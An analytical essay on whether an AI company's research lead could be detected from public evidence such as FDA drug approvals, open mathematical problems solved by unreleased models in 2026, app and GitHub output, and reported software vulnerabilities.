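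The 2026 count also includes drugs that the FDA rejected in 2025, when it sent 19 rejection letters for 18 novel drugs. It rejected copper histidinate for Menkes disease, apitegromab for spinal muscular atrophy and the bevacizumab eye treatment that year, then approved all three in 2026. Its objections to the first two concerned manufacturing sites. If the FDA had approved all three in 2025, that year's total would have been 49, and the 2026 count in late November would have been 47.

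The government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 may have affected the timing of approvals. According to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Small-Molecule Drugs & Product Innovation*, for 43 days the FDA could not accept new applications that required a fee. Companies that saw the shutdown coming had a reason to apply by late September. Decisions on those applications would have been due in late May under priority review and in late September under standard review. Ten of the 46 approvals came in the last ten days of either May or September. This is consistent with an effect from the shutdown, though such an effect would explain the busy months better than the annual total.

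Extra staff are unlikely to have caused the rise. Eglovitch describes early retirements, buyouts and layoffs at the FDA in 2025, and the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Vouchers and leftover applications probably explain part of the rise, and the rest is within normal yearly variation.

### Rentosertib and the other near-successes

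Bloomberg Law published *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn't That Far Away* in May 2026. Whether the FDA has since approved such a drug depends on how "AI-designed" is defined.

Rentosertib has one of the strongest claims to being called AI-designed. It is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, used one set of models to choose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and another to propose molecules that would block it. Ren and colleagues at the company reported in *Nature Biotechnology* (2024) that going from choosing the target to naming a candidate took about 18 months. The project started in 2019, and the first person received the drug in 2021.

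Xu, Ren and colleagues published the phase 2 trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Mainly to test safety, they randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Side effects or other medical problems occurred in 12 of the 17 patients on placebo, 13 of the 18 on the lowest dose and 15 of the 18 in each of the other two groups. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

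The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group. An increase is encouraging because existing drugs for the disease mostly slow the decline. But the 95% confidence intervals were wide and overlapped, from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. With 18 patients and 12 weeks of treatment, a few unusual results could have changed the average substantially.

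The published difference was also smaller than the one Insilico first announced. In November 2024 the company said lung capacity had fallen by 62.3 ml in the placebo group, which implied a benefit of about 161 ml. The paper gave the same figure for the drug group but a smaller fall for the placebo group, which implies a benefit of about 119 ml, about a quarter less.

Phase 3 began in July 2026. At the average pace, it would finish in late 2029 and lead to approval in early 2031, twelve years after the project started. The approval would mostly be evidence about the AI of 2019 and 2020, when Insilico chose the target and designed the molecule.

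Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is closer to approval. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it with the software company Schrödinger, whose programs use physics to estimate how tightly a molecule will bind to its target. Machine learning can extend such estimates to many more molecules. In a phase 2 trial with 259 patients, symptoms improved by at least 75% in about two-thirds of those on the two highest doses, compared with 6% of those on placebo. The Japanese company Takeda, which had bought zasocitinib, announced in December 2025 that the drug had also succeeded in two phase 3 trials. It was not on the FDA's list of approvals in October 2026.

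Lirafugratinib, formerly RLY-4008, did win approval. Relay Therapeutics designed it to block FGFR2, a protein that drives some bile duct cancers, without blocking closely related proteins, which would cause side effects. The proteins look very similar in still images, so Relay and D. E. Shaw Research simulated how their atoms move and found differences that chemists could exploit. The approval notice from the FDA (2026) names Elevar Therapeutics, which had licensed the drug from Relay. The main trial had no comparison group, according to OncLive's *FDA Approves Lirafugratinib for Pretreated, Locally Advanced or Metastatic Cholangiocarcinoma* (2026).

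Relay's simulations calculated physical forces, whereas machine learning finds patterns in data. If any heavy use of computing counts as AI, lirafugratinib could be called AI-designed, but much older drugs would then also be candidates for the first AI-designed drug.

| What counts as an AI-designed drug | FDA approval |
|---|---|
| Computer models helped chemists design the molecule | Dorzolamide for glaucoma, 1994, often cited as the first |
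| AI suggested a new use for an existing drug | Baricitinib for Covid-19, 2022 |
| Long simulations of a moving protein guided the design | Lirafugratinib, September 2026 |
| Generative AI proposed the molecule | None known; rentosertib is in phase 3 |
| A frontier model of 2025 or 2026 designed the molecule | None known, and unlikely before about 2030 |

Only the last row matters for detecting a current lead in AI research. Finding a new use for an existing drug can be quicker, though. The company BenevolentAI suggested in February 2020 that the arthritis drug baricitinib might help Covid-19 patients, and the FDA approved it for that purpose 27 months later. A leader in AI research could find many such uses, but they would not appear in the count of novel drugs.

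### What outsiders can see before approval

A drug leaves evidence before it is approved, and American law requires some of it. The times in the table assume that a company starts preparing for trials as soon as it has a drug candidate and that phase 1 takes the average 2.3 years.

| Trace | When it could appear | Does the law require it to be public? |
|---|---|---|
| Patent application | 18 months after filing | Only if the company files one |
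| Application to begin human trials | About 1 year after design | No; the FDA generally keeps it confidential |
| Phase 1 registration | About 1 year after design | No |
| Phase 2 registration | About 3.3 years after design | Yes, for most trials under FDA rules |
| Trial results | Usually a year after the main data are complete | Yes, but the company can delay them by up to two more years for an unapproved drug |
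| Licensing deal | At any time | Only if it is important to a listed company's investors |

Companies must register a phase 2 or phase 3 trial on a public website within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They often register phase 1 trials too, partly because leading medical journals won't publish results from unregistered trials. The entry lists the drug, the disease and the number of patients, but the company doesn't have to disclose how it designed the molecule. An observer could see that one company was testing an unusual number of drugs without knowing whether AI was responsible.

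Trial registrations are easy to monitor. The Priority Review counted 14 new phase 3 trials by industry in the week of 16 November 2026. The FDA also publishes how many applications it receives to begin human trials. It received over 3,000 in 2025, similar to recent years, so there was no sign of a surge by the end of that year. But the total includes a lot of academic research, so a few dozen extra drugs from one company would not stand out.

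Patents may come earlier, and the chemical structure in them can reveal what a company is working on. But companies have some freedom over when to file. Filing early protects the molecule from rivals, but filing later extends protection further into the years when the drug is on sale, so a company confident that nobody else will find the molecule can wait.

Licensing deals show what a buyer was willing to pay after examining confidential data. The upfront payment is more informative than the headline figure, most of which usually depends on later success. In January 2024 Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, announced partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth up to nearly $3 billion, of which $82.5 million was upfront. Takeda paid $4 billion upfront for zasocitinib, but the drug had already done well in phase 2.

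Trial success rates could also reveal better drug design before any drug is approved. AI companies often say that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs succeed in phase 1. The figure comes from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), which found that 21 of 24 such drugs had passed. With so few drugs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%. In phase 2, only four of ten had succeeded. The true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so it may be no better than the historical 29%. The analysis also included vaccines and existing drugs with new uses, so it does not measure the success of AI-designed molecules alone.

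The phase 1 result suggests that AI may help chemists make safer molecules, but choosing the right target is harder. An improvement in phase 2 would matter most, since doubling the phase 2 pass rate to 58% would double the approvals from the same number of candidates. An observer would need results from dozens of one company's drugs to be confident of such a change, and the average phase 2 trial takes more than three years.

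A lead would show up sooner in the number of trials than in approvals. At historical success rates, a leader would have to put about 127 drugs into phase 1 to add ten approvals to a single year's count. Around 66 of them would reach phase 2, where the company would have to register the trials. That many registrations from one company would be hard to overlook, and they would appear about eight years before the approvals. But they would still come 40 months after the AI designed the drugs, and four of the six technological leads that Bostrom compared ended within that time.

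## Open mathematical problems solved by unreleased models in 2026

A mathematical proof can be published within days of its discovery because it doesn't require clinical trials, manufacturing or regulatory approval. In 2026, AI models solved famous open problems faster than in any previous year. The table lists the main results, most of which came from models that the public could not use.

| Announced | Result | Model | Public at the time? |
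|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Counterexample to the unit distance conjecture | Unnamed OpenAI reasoning model | No |
| 1 August | Ten results in mathematics and computer science | Internal version of OpenAI's Astra | No; release began on 3 September |
| 8 September | Solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI model in training since 28 August | No |
| 6 October | Results on 372 open problems | The same OpenAI model | No |
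| 26 October | Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | An OpenAI model and, separately, an internal Claude model | Not the Claude model |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Internal Claude models | No |

### From the unit distance problem to the Riemann hypothesis

Early in the year, the AI companies did not look especially far ahead. Much of the work was on problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester had collected about a thousand of them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes Bloom's surprise that hobbyists and undergraduates with public models were solving more of them than the companies were. In January, for example, Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto and his friend Liam Price solved one with GPT-5.2 Pro.

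On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the unit distance problem. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points, and most mathematicians believed him. The model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows, using ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI had been testing a new general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems.

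The ten results of 1 August covered a much wider range, including new limits on how densely spheres can pack in many dimensions and a proof that non-sofic groups exist, previously a central open question in group theory. OpenAI chose problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Its model also wrote each argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

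Accounts of the cost differ. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000, or about $200 per problem, using the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the company already sold. Tokens are the pieces of text by which companies charge for AI. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reported just under $2,000 for each problem, which would allow a total of nearly $20,000. Neither figure includes the cost of developing Astra, writing the manuscripts or attempting problems that the model failed to solve.

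The next result was on one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which have each carried a $1 million prize since 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. The company ran 10,000 AI agents, which found the proof in 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). They finished on 5 September, eight days after OpenAI began training the model.

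OpenAI disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September. On 6 October the company published 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. It also included a negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions.

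Three weeks later, on 26 October, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a Lean proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that gives a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, and asks whether any assignment of values satisfies them all. With n variables, a computer can always try all 2ⁿ assignments. The hypothesis held that the worst-case time for any method would grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. Researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The refutations leave open whether P equals NP, because an algorithm can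 beat the old limit and still take far longer than any polynomial in n.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026), the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge released it as millions of lines of Lean code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026) reports that the method extends to the generalised hypothesis, which covers a family of functions similar to the Riemann zeta function. On 23 November, according to Herbst's *167 Years, Then a Week* (2026), Anthropic released a proof of a problem that computer scientists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP.

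### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

Judging whether the number of famous results is unusual requires a comparison with earlier years. In August, METR judged in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that mathematics had probably sped up but was hard to benchmark. In December, djbinder proposed a benchmark in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), which ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved in each period. Thirty-two had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the average was less than one a year. The earlier record for a whole year was four.

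Suppose, generously, that the record year had been normal. One would then expect two resolutions in six months. If problems fall independently and at a constant average rate, the number resolved follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 32 or more is

P(N ≥ 32) = e⁻² × (2³²/32! + 2³³/33! + …) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁷,

or about 2 in 10²⁷. Almost all of it comes from the first term, because seeing 33 would be much less likely again. Using the true long-run average instead of the record would make the chance far smaller.

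Mathematical problems aren't solved independently of one another. A new method can resolve several at once, and a company can save up its results and publish them on one day. Suppose that problems were always solved in groups of four. The record rate would then produce an average of half a group in six months, and the observed count would equal eight groups. The chance of eight or more is about 6 in 100 million. Grouping therefore makes the burst far less improbable, but chance still can't explain it.

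These six months were chosen because the burst happened in them, so a fair test should allow for all the other periods that might have caught someone's attention. A six-month window could have started on any of about 12,400 days from 1992 to 2025. Multiplying the original probability by that number gives an upper limit of about 3 in 10²³, which is still very small.

The choice of list has more effect on what the figure means. Companies aim their models at famous problems, partly because a solution makes headlines, so the share resolved is probably higher among the 100 most-discussed than among open problems in general. Ranking by mentions can also distort the comparison over time, because a newly solved problem attracts papers, and a ranking that includes recent mentions would favour the problems that AI has just solved. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems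 by having language models compare pairs and judge which is more important. OpenAI's October release covered 90 of those 500, or 18%, though it solved only special cases of some. Both lists show a burst of solutions, but they don't show that a third of all open problems were solved in half a year.

A list of famous problems also becomes less useful as an indicator as its problems are solved. At most 68 of the 100 remained unsolved after those six months, and at the same pace the rest would be solved in little more than a year.

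Longer and more obscure lists have a different weakness, because some of their "open" problems already have solutions. In January a team led by Google DeepMind tested 700 problems from Bloom's list, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. Counting every change from "open" to "solved" would have given 13 advances, although nine of the solutions were already in the literature. At Christmas 2025, Barreto announced the solution to a problem that Erdős had settled in a 1977 paper. Mathematicians are much less likely to overlook an old solution to one of the 100 problems they discuss most.

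Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, according to djbinder. The share in OpenAI's October release was also about a fifth. These figures do not support the common suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which may need only a long search.

### How many attempts failed

Critics asked early on how OpenAI had chosen its problems. Willison pointed out in August that the company had not said how many it had tried without success. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems but said it had not spent much on each.

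In October OpenAI published statistics on its attempts along with the results. It estimated in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put the number of problems attempted at about 4,000, so the model obtained results on roughly 9%. They estimate, very roughly, that three hours of Pro costs between $100 and $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole effort would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, which is still cheap for 372 results.

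The success rate depends heavily on which problems a company includes. In May, a second Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or 2.5%. Yicai's Chinese-language *OpenAI Internal Model Cracks a Millennium Problem in 88 Hours* (2026) reported that OpenAI's September model solved up to 48% of a selected set, nearly three times Astra's best score. The sets differ too much to compare the companies by success rate. Comparing OpenAI's two models is more useful because both attempted the same set.

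Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a complaint from the mathematician Henry Wilton that OpenAI had shared neither its selection method nor its failure rates. He was largely wrong about the failure rates, but the number of attempts does not show how OpenAI chose the problems. If it left out problems that looked hopeless, the 9% success rate would overstate the model's ability on open problems generally. The burst of 372 results would still be real, however many attempts it took.

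### A lead over the public of at least a month

The simplest way to measure a lead over the public is to count the days between a result and the release of a model that could have produced it. OpenAI announced the ten results on 1 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the date of Willison's (2026) post about the launch. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a rollout to a limited set of organisations, then to paying users over the following days. The gap is 33 days, plus however long OpenAI had the results before announcing them.

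OpenAI's model found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, and the company was still preparing to release the model on 6 October, so the gap was at least 31 days. The gap for the May result is less certain because OpenAI did not name the model that produced it. If Astra was at least as capable as that model, the gap was no more than 106 days.

But some of the August results did not require an unreleased model. Alpöge gave the ten problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable, which was already publicly available. He used a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five within 24 hours. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi also reports that both Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the existence of non-sofic groups in their ordinary chat interfaces. That problem was not among Alpöge's five, so public models could solve at least six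 of the ten.

Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, complained that OpenAI had run no control group. The mathematician Elliot Glazer suspected that the company had made an unusual effort to get results and that Astra was not a big improvement on Sol. thezvi agrees that a control would have been more responsible but thinks the comparison makes the older models look better than they are, because Alpöge knew that an AI could solve all ten problems, whereas OpenAI had to find them among others that its model couldn't solve. Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker form of one of the ten results in 2016, had tried GPT-5.5 on the full version about a month earlier and got little out of it.

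The August results are therefore weak evidence of a lead in ability, and OpenAI's advantage was partly its willingness to try. The October results are stronger evidence. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, had repeatedly tried and failed to solve one of those problems with ChatGPT. This failure, together with the near-tripling of Astra's best score, suggests that by September OpenAI had a model much more capable than any the public could use.

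### How far ahead of its rivals OpenAI was

None of this shows a lead over rivals. The Poisson calculation rules out the old rate of progress, but several companies with equally good models could have caused the burst together. If a burst this large was 90% likely with one company ahead and 80% likely with several level, an observer who started with a 20% estimate for a single leader should raise it only to 22%. Rivals also had unreleased models. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentioned a research version of Claude in September and reported mathematical advances at Google.

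Near-simultaneous results are more informative, because they limit how far ahead anyone can have been on a given problem. Navier–Stokes is a messy example. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had a breakthrough on 15 August, three weeks before OpenAI's agents found a proof. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer his question about training.

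This isn't a clean independent rediscovery, because even a rumour can help a company work out where 10,000 agents might succeed. The three weeks also aren't a fair comparison of AI systems, because two expert mathematicians guided one project for a year while the other ran for 88 hours. If anything, the speed of OpenAI's agents suggests that its model was ahead of the tools Buckmaster and Alpöge had used, some of which were also OpenAI's.

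The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a much better test. Claude found its algorithm ten days before OpenAI published, so it can't have learned the method from OpenAI's paper. OpenAI's model may still have solved the problem first, since its proof must have existed for some time before publication. But if OpenAI used the model it began training on 28 August, OpenAI could have been at most seven weeks ahead on this problem, and Anthropic may well have been ahead. Ranking the two companies by publication date would credit OpenAI with a lead it might not have had.

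Work on the Riemann hypothesis also suggests a short lead, though less directly. OpenAI's October release included a proof of a weaker statement, that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function never have a real part above 7/8. The full hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2. Leech and colleagues think OpenAI used far more than the usual three hours of computing on its result. Anthropic had the full proof 45 days later. Alpöge could read OpenAI's proof in the meantime, so his was not a rediscovery of the same result, but it does show that OpenAI failed to build on its early result to prove the full hypothesis first.

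OpenAI may have had a real lead over Anthropic in mathematics that autumn. No rival published anything like the 372 results of October, and matching a leader on one problem is easier than matching it on hundreds. On the problems where outsiders can compare the two companies, the lead looks more like weeks than months, which would put it near the short end of the leads in Bostrom's six technology races.

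### Why mathematics moved first, and who decided to publish

Mathematics suits AI partly because the research happens entirely in text. A model can try an argument, find the error and start again without ordering materials or recruiting patients. Many open problems also have exact statements, and lists such as Bloom's make it easy to give a model thousands of them at a time.

Checking a proof can also be quick. After the agents found the Navier–Stokes proof, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. OpenAI announced the result three days after the discovery, far sooner than a patent application would have appeared. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, but that statement may be short even when the proof is very long. The statement of OpenAI's result on the zeta function is nine lines long, and the accompanying paper is 199 pages.

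Some results were harder to check. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Wilton expected the checking to take months. Understanding the proofs takes even longer. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost no human had yet understood any of them. An observer looking for a lead doesn't have to wait until people understand a proof, because a verified proof is already evidence of what the model can do.

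But outsiders learned of these results only because the companies disclosed them. On 21 September OpenAI announced that it had more than 100 solutions but did not publish the proofs. Its manuscript of the Unique Games proof is dated 23 September and became public 13 days later. Anthropic also held back its 3-SAT algorithm for some time. These delays were short, but nothing required either company to publish.

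OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent group, AGMAI, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI advises AI companies on how to release results but cannot decide for them. According to the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the group's first advice was that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. The association condemned OpenAI for ignoring this. If companies followed that advice, their unreleased models would stop producing the solutions that were the best indicator of a research lead in 2026, even as the models kept improving.

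The association also objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson replied that anyone may try to solve open problems, and that keeping AI away from them would serve mathematicians' careers more than the public. Wilton worried about the effect on the field, because open problems give mathematicians common goals and a way to measure progress, and a mass release uses up many of them at once.

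The critics had a stronger case on practical value. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly to process signals, and breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. The old method takes time proportional to n log n for n data points, and the new one replaces log n with log n to the power of about 0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, that would cut the running time by less than one part in a trillion, even if the new method had no extra overheads. Aaronson still expects some of the ideas to prove useful once people understand them, as has often happened in mathematics.

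The lack of immediate uses hardly weakens the results as evidence of an AI research lead, since a proof can be extremely difficult and commercially worthless. It also helps explain why the companies published them. Publishing a theorem brings prestige and may attract researchers, while keeping it secret would earn almost nothing. Jacob Tsimerman, who had praised the unit distance proof in May, announced in July, on the day he received the Fields Medal, that he was leaving academia for OpenAI. The companies were less open about results with more dangerous uses. In December, both withheld the details of weaknesses that their models had found in widely used cryptography.

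## New software and reported security flaws

App stores usually approve a submission within days, so a software company can release its work almost as quickly as a mathematician can post a proof. Software also has users, so outsiders can check whether anyone wants it. If an AI research lead produces commercial products, the first ones will probably be software.

### The flood that had not come by 2025

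Mike Judge, a developer who had adopted AI coding tools early, argued in *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025) that the tools could not be working as well as programmers claimed. Shovelware is cheap software released in bulk. Judge thought that a large gain in productivity should have led to far more new apps, games and websites. His charts of new releases were "flat at best", and he could not tell from them when AI coding had become common.

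Judge's doubts began with an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The developers believed AI made them 20% faster, but it made them 19% slower. Judge then timed his own work and measured a median slowdown of 21%. He had too little data to rule out chance, though he thought a doubling of his speed would have been obvious.

Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, replied that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just as the tools became useful. He had recently built a small program with about three hours of attention that would have taken him weeks by hand. He also pointed out that skilled developers could be working much faster even without a surge in new software. This second objection matters more for detecting a lead, because one company can speed up enormously while the industry total stays flat.

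### Twice as many apps and 2% more downloads

Judge's charts were soon out of date. Tilley (2026), in *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that the number of new apps a year on Apple's App Store fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. Developers released 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, reports that releases doubled over the first half of the year, nearly matching the total for all of 2025.

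A second firm, Appfigures, counts fewer apps but finds a similar pattern. *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (Appfigures, 2025) reports 491,000 new apps in 2020, when the pandemic briefly raised demand, 424,000 in 2023 and 557,000 in 2025. According to Digital Today (2026), Appfigures counted 104% more launches on the two main app stores in April 2026 than a year earlier. The large increase in new phone apps therefore came within months of Judge's article.

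The increase in new software was slower to reach video games. Judge had expected 10,000 Tetris clones on Steam, the largest store for computer games. Steam added 14,111 games in 2023 and 18,558 in 2024, but only 19,008 by 12 December 2025, according to GamingOnLinux's *Over 19,000 games have released on Steam in 2025* (2025). The marketing site How To Market A Game calculates that releases rose 11% over the full year, the third-smallest rise since 2017, when Steam began accepting games from anyone who paid $100. Games need art, sound and design as well as code, which may be why coding tools had less effect on them.

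The largest increases were on GitHub, a platform where developers store and share code. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports 7.38 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. AI agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) in March and over 40% in September. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reports sixfold growth in commits and fourfold growth in merged pull requests (those a project has accepted).

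| Measure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Commits on GitHub, September 2026 | More than fivefold |
| Merged pull requests on GitHub | About fourfold |
| New apps in the App Store, first half of 2026 | About twofold |
| App Store downloads, first half of 2026 | Up 2% |

The increase shrinks at each step from writing code to using it. The 2% figure for downloads comes from Mendes, and TechSpot (2026) attributes much of the surge to people with little or no coding experience. Many of the new apps probably have hardly any users. But downloads are a strict test, because people have limited time and would not install twice as many apps even if the new ones were excellent. A better test would be whether new apps are replacing established ones.

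### How one company's burst would differ

GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) describes growth in "every industry, every field, and every kind of builder". When thousands of unrelated developers speed up at the same time, the most likely cause is a tool that all of them can use, and several were available, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Replit. The same growth could have occurred with one AI company far ahead or with five at the same level, so it is not evidence of a single leader.

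App totals could also hide a real leader. If one company had released 1,000 excellent apps in the first half of 2026, they would have made up only about 0.2% of the new apps in Apple's store. To find such a company, an observer would have to count releases by publisher and look for one that launched finished products in many unrelated markets with very few staff. The products would need to win users, and competitors with access to the best public tools would have to fail to match them for several months, since otherwise the company might only have been the first to try.

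Such a company could still be a false alarm. It might have bought a dozen smaller firms, or run a campaign like SoftBank's with apps instead of patents. Timing would help rule this out. Products that appeared before any public model could have built them would suggest an unreleased one, as the mathematical results of autumn 2026 did.

A leader could also write a lot of software without releasing any. An AI company's most valuable program may be one that makes its next model cheaper to train, and that program would never appear in an app store. GitHub's totals generally include private projects, but they combine everyone's work, and a large AI company could keep its code on its own servers.

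### Where discovery sped up, according to METR

App counts measure output, whether or not it contains anything new. In August 2026 METR looked for faster growth in discoveries, which it defined as any advance in public knowledge. It gathered every regular data series it could find and checked whether each had grown faster since January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warned that some mistakes probably remained.

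Security flaws, which are mistakes in software that an attacker could use, showed the clearest acceleration. Vendors and researchers record them in public databases under standard identifiers called CVEs. The table compares four sources, and its pace column assumes that flaws continued to appear at the same rate for the rest of 2026.

| Source | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Pace compared with 2025 | 2026 flaws credited to AI |
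|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections | 6 | 39 by 5 August | About 11 times | 18, and perhaps 9 more |
| curl, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | About 8 times | 15 |
| Firefox, a web browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August | About 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | About 2.5 times | 26 |

By early August, the American national database, which covers all kinds of software, had recorded as many flaws as in all of 2025, a pace about 1.7 times as high. The credits for finding flaws probably understate AI's role. In its records, Microsoft credits AI with finding only 1.3% of its flaws, but it told customers in July to expect more security updates because AI was helping defenders find problems. The credits for curl are also vague, since 14 of the 15 give someone's employer, an AI security firm, rather than the method used to find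 the flaw.

METR was less sure about mathematics. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July, about twice the 2025 monthly average of 368. But not every paper contains an important discovery, and METR found few recent solutions in the older lists of open problems it checked. Most of the year's famous results came after the note.

METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, meaning improvements that make software faster or more efficient. It followed seven series:

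- The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year since 2013 on the scale used to rank players, and AI has had almost no part in this.
- Gurobi, a commercial program for scheduling and planning problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its annual releases from 2022 to 2025. Its 2026 release had not yet appeared.
- In MIPLIB, a public library of similar problems, the largest waves of improved solutions came in late 2019 and early 2020.
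- Nobody had set a new record since October 2023 in the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a large file of Wikipedia text.
- The theoretical limit on how fast computers can multiply large matrices has barely moved since 2010, and people proved every improvement.
- In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, AI had made five credited contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.
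- In a similar contest for image recognition, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which was not unusually large by past standards.

This result puzzled METR. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues had improved the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing. METR suggested several reasons why fields might differ. People may have spent far more on searching for security flaws, AI may be better suited to some problems than others, and poor data may hide progress in some fields.

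METR's other suggestion, and the one most relevant to a possible lead, was secrecy. AI companies have good reason to keep cheaper ways of training or running a model secret. OpenAI has said that its GPT-5.6 Sol model helped to make its own text generation over 15% more efficient, and such a gain would not appear in any of the seven series. Anthropic has also limited how much its public model Claude Fable 5 helps with developing advanced language models. The optimisation series could therefore miss even a large lead.

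### Many more known flaws, slightly more known attacks

Databases of exploited flaws, which attackers have used against real targets, grew much more slowly than databases of reported flaws. METR quotes the security company VulnCheck, which found 45% more newly reported flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more exploited ones. The ratio of exploited to reported flaws therefore fell by about a quarter. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a stricter list of exploited flaws, which also grew only slightly.

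One explanation is that much of the rise consists of minor flaws. METR found that the more serious categories had generally grown less, though they had also accelerated. Curl's maintainers rated 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI as low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Databases count trivial and dangerous flaws equally, so simple totals exaggerate the importance of AI's discoveries.

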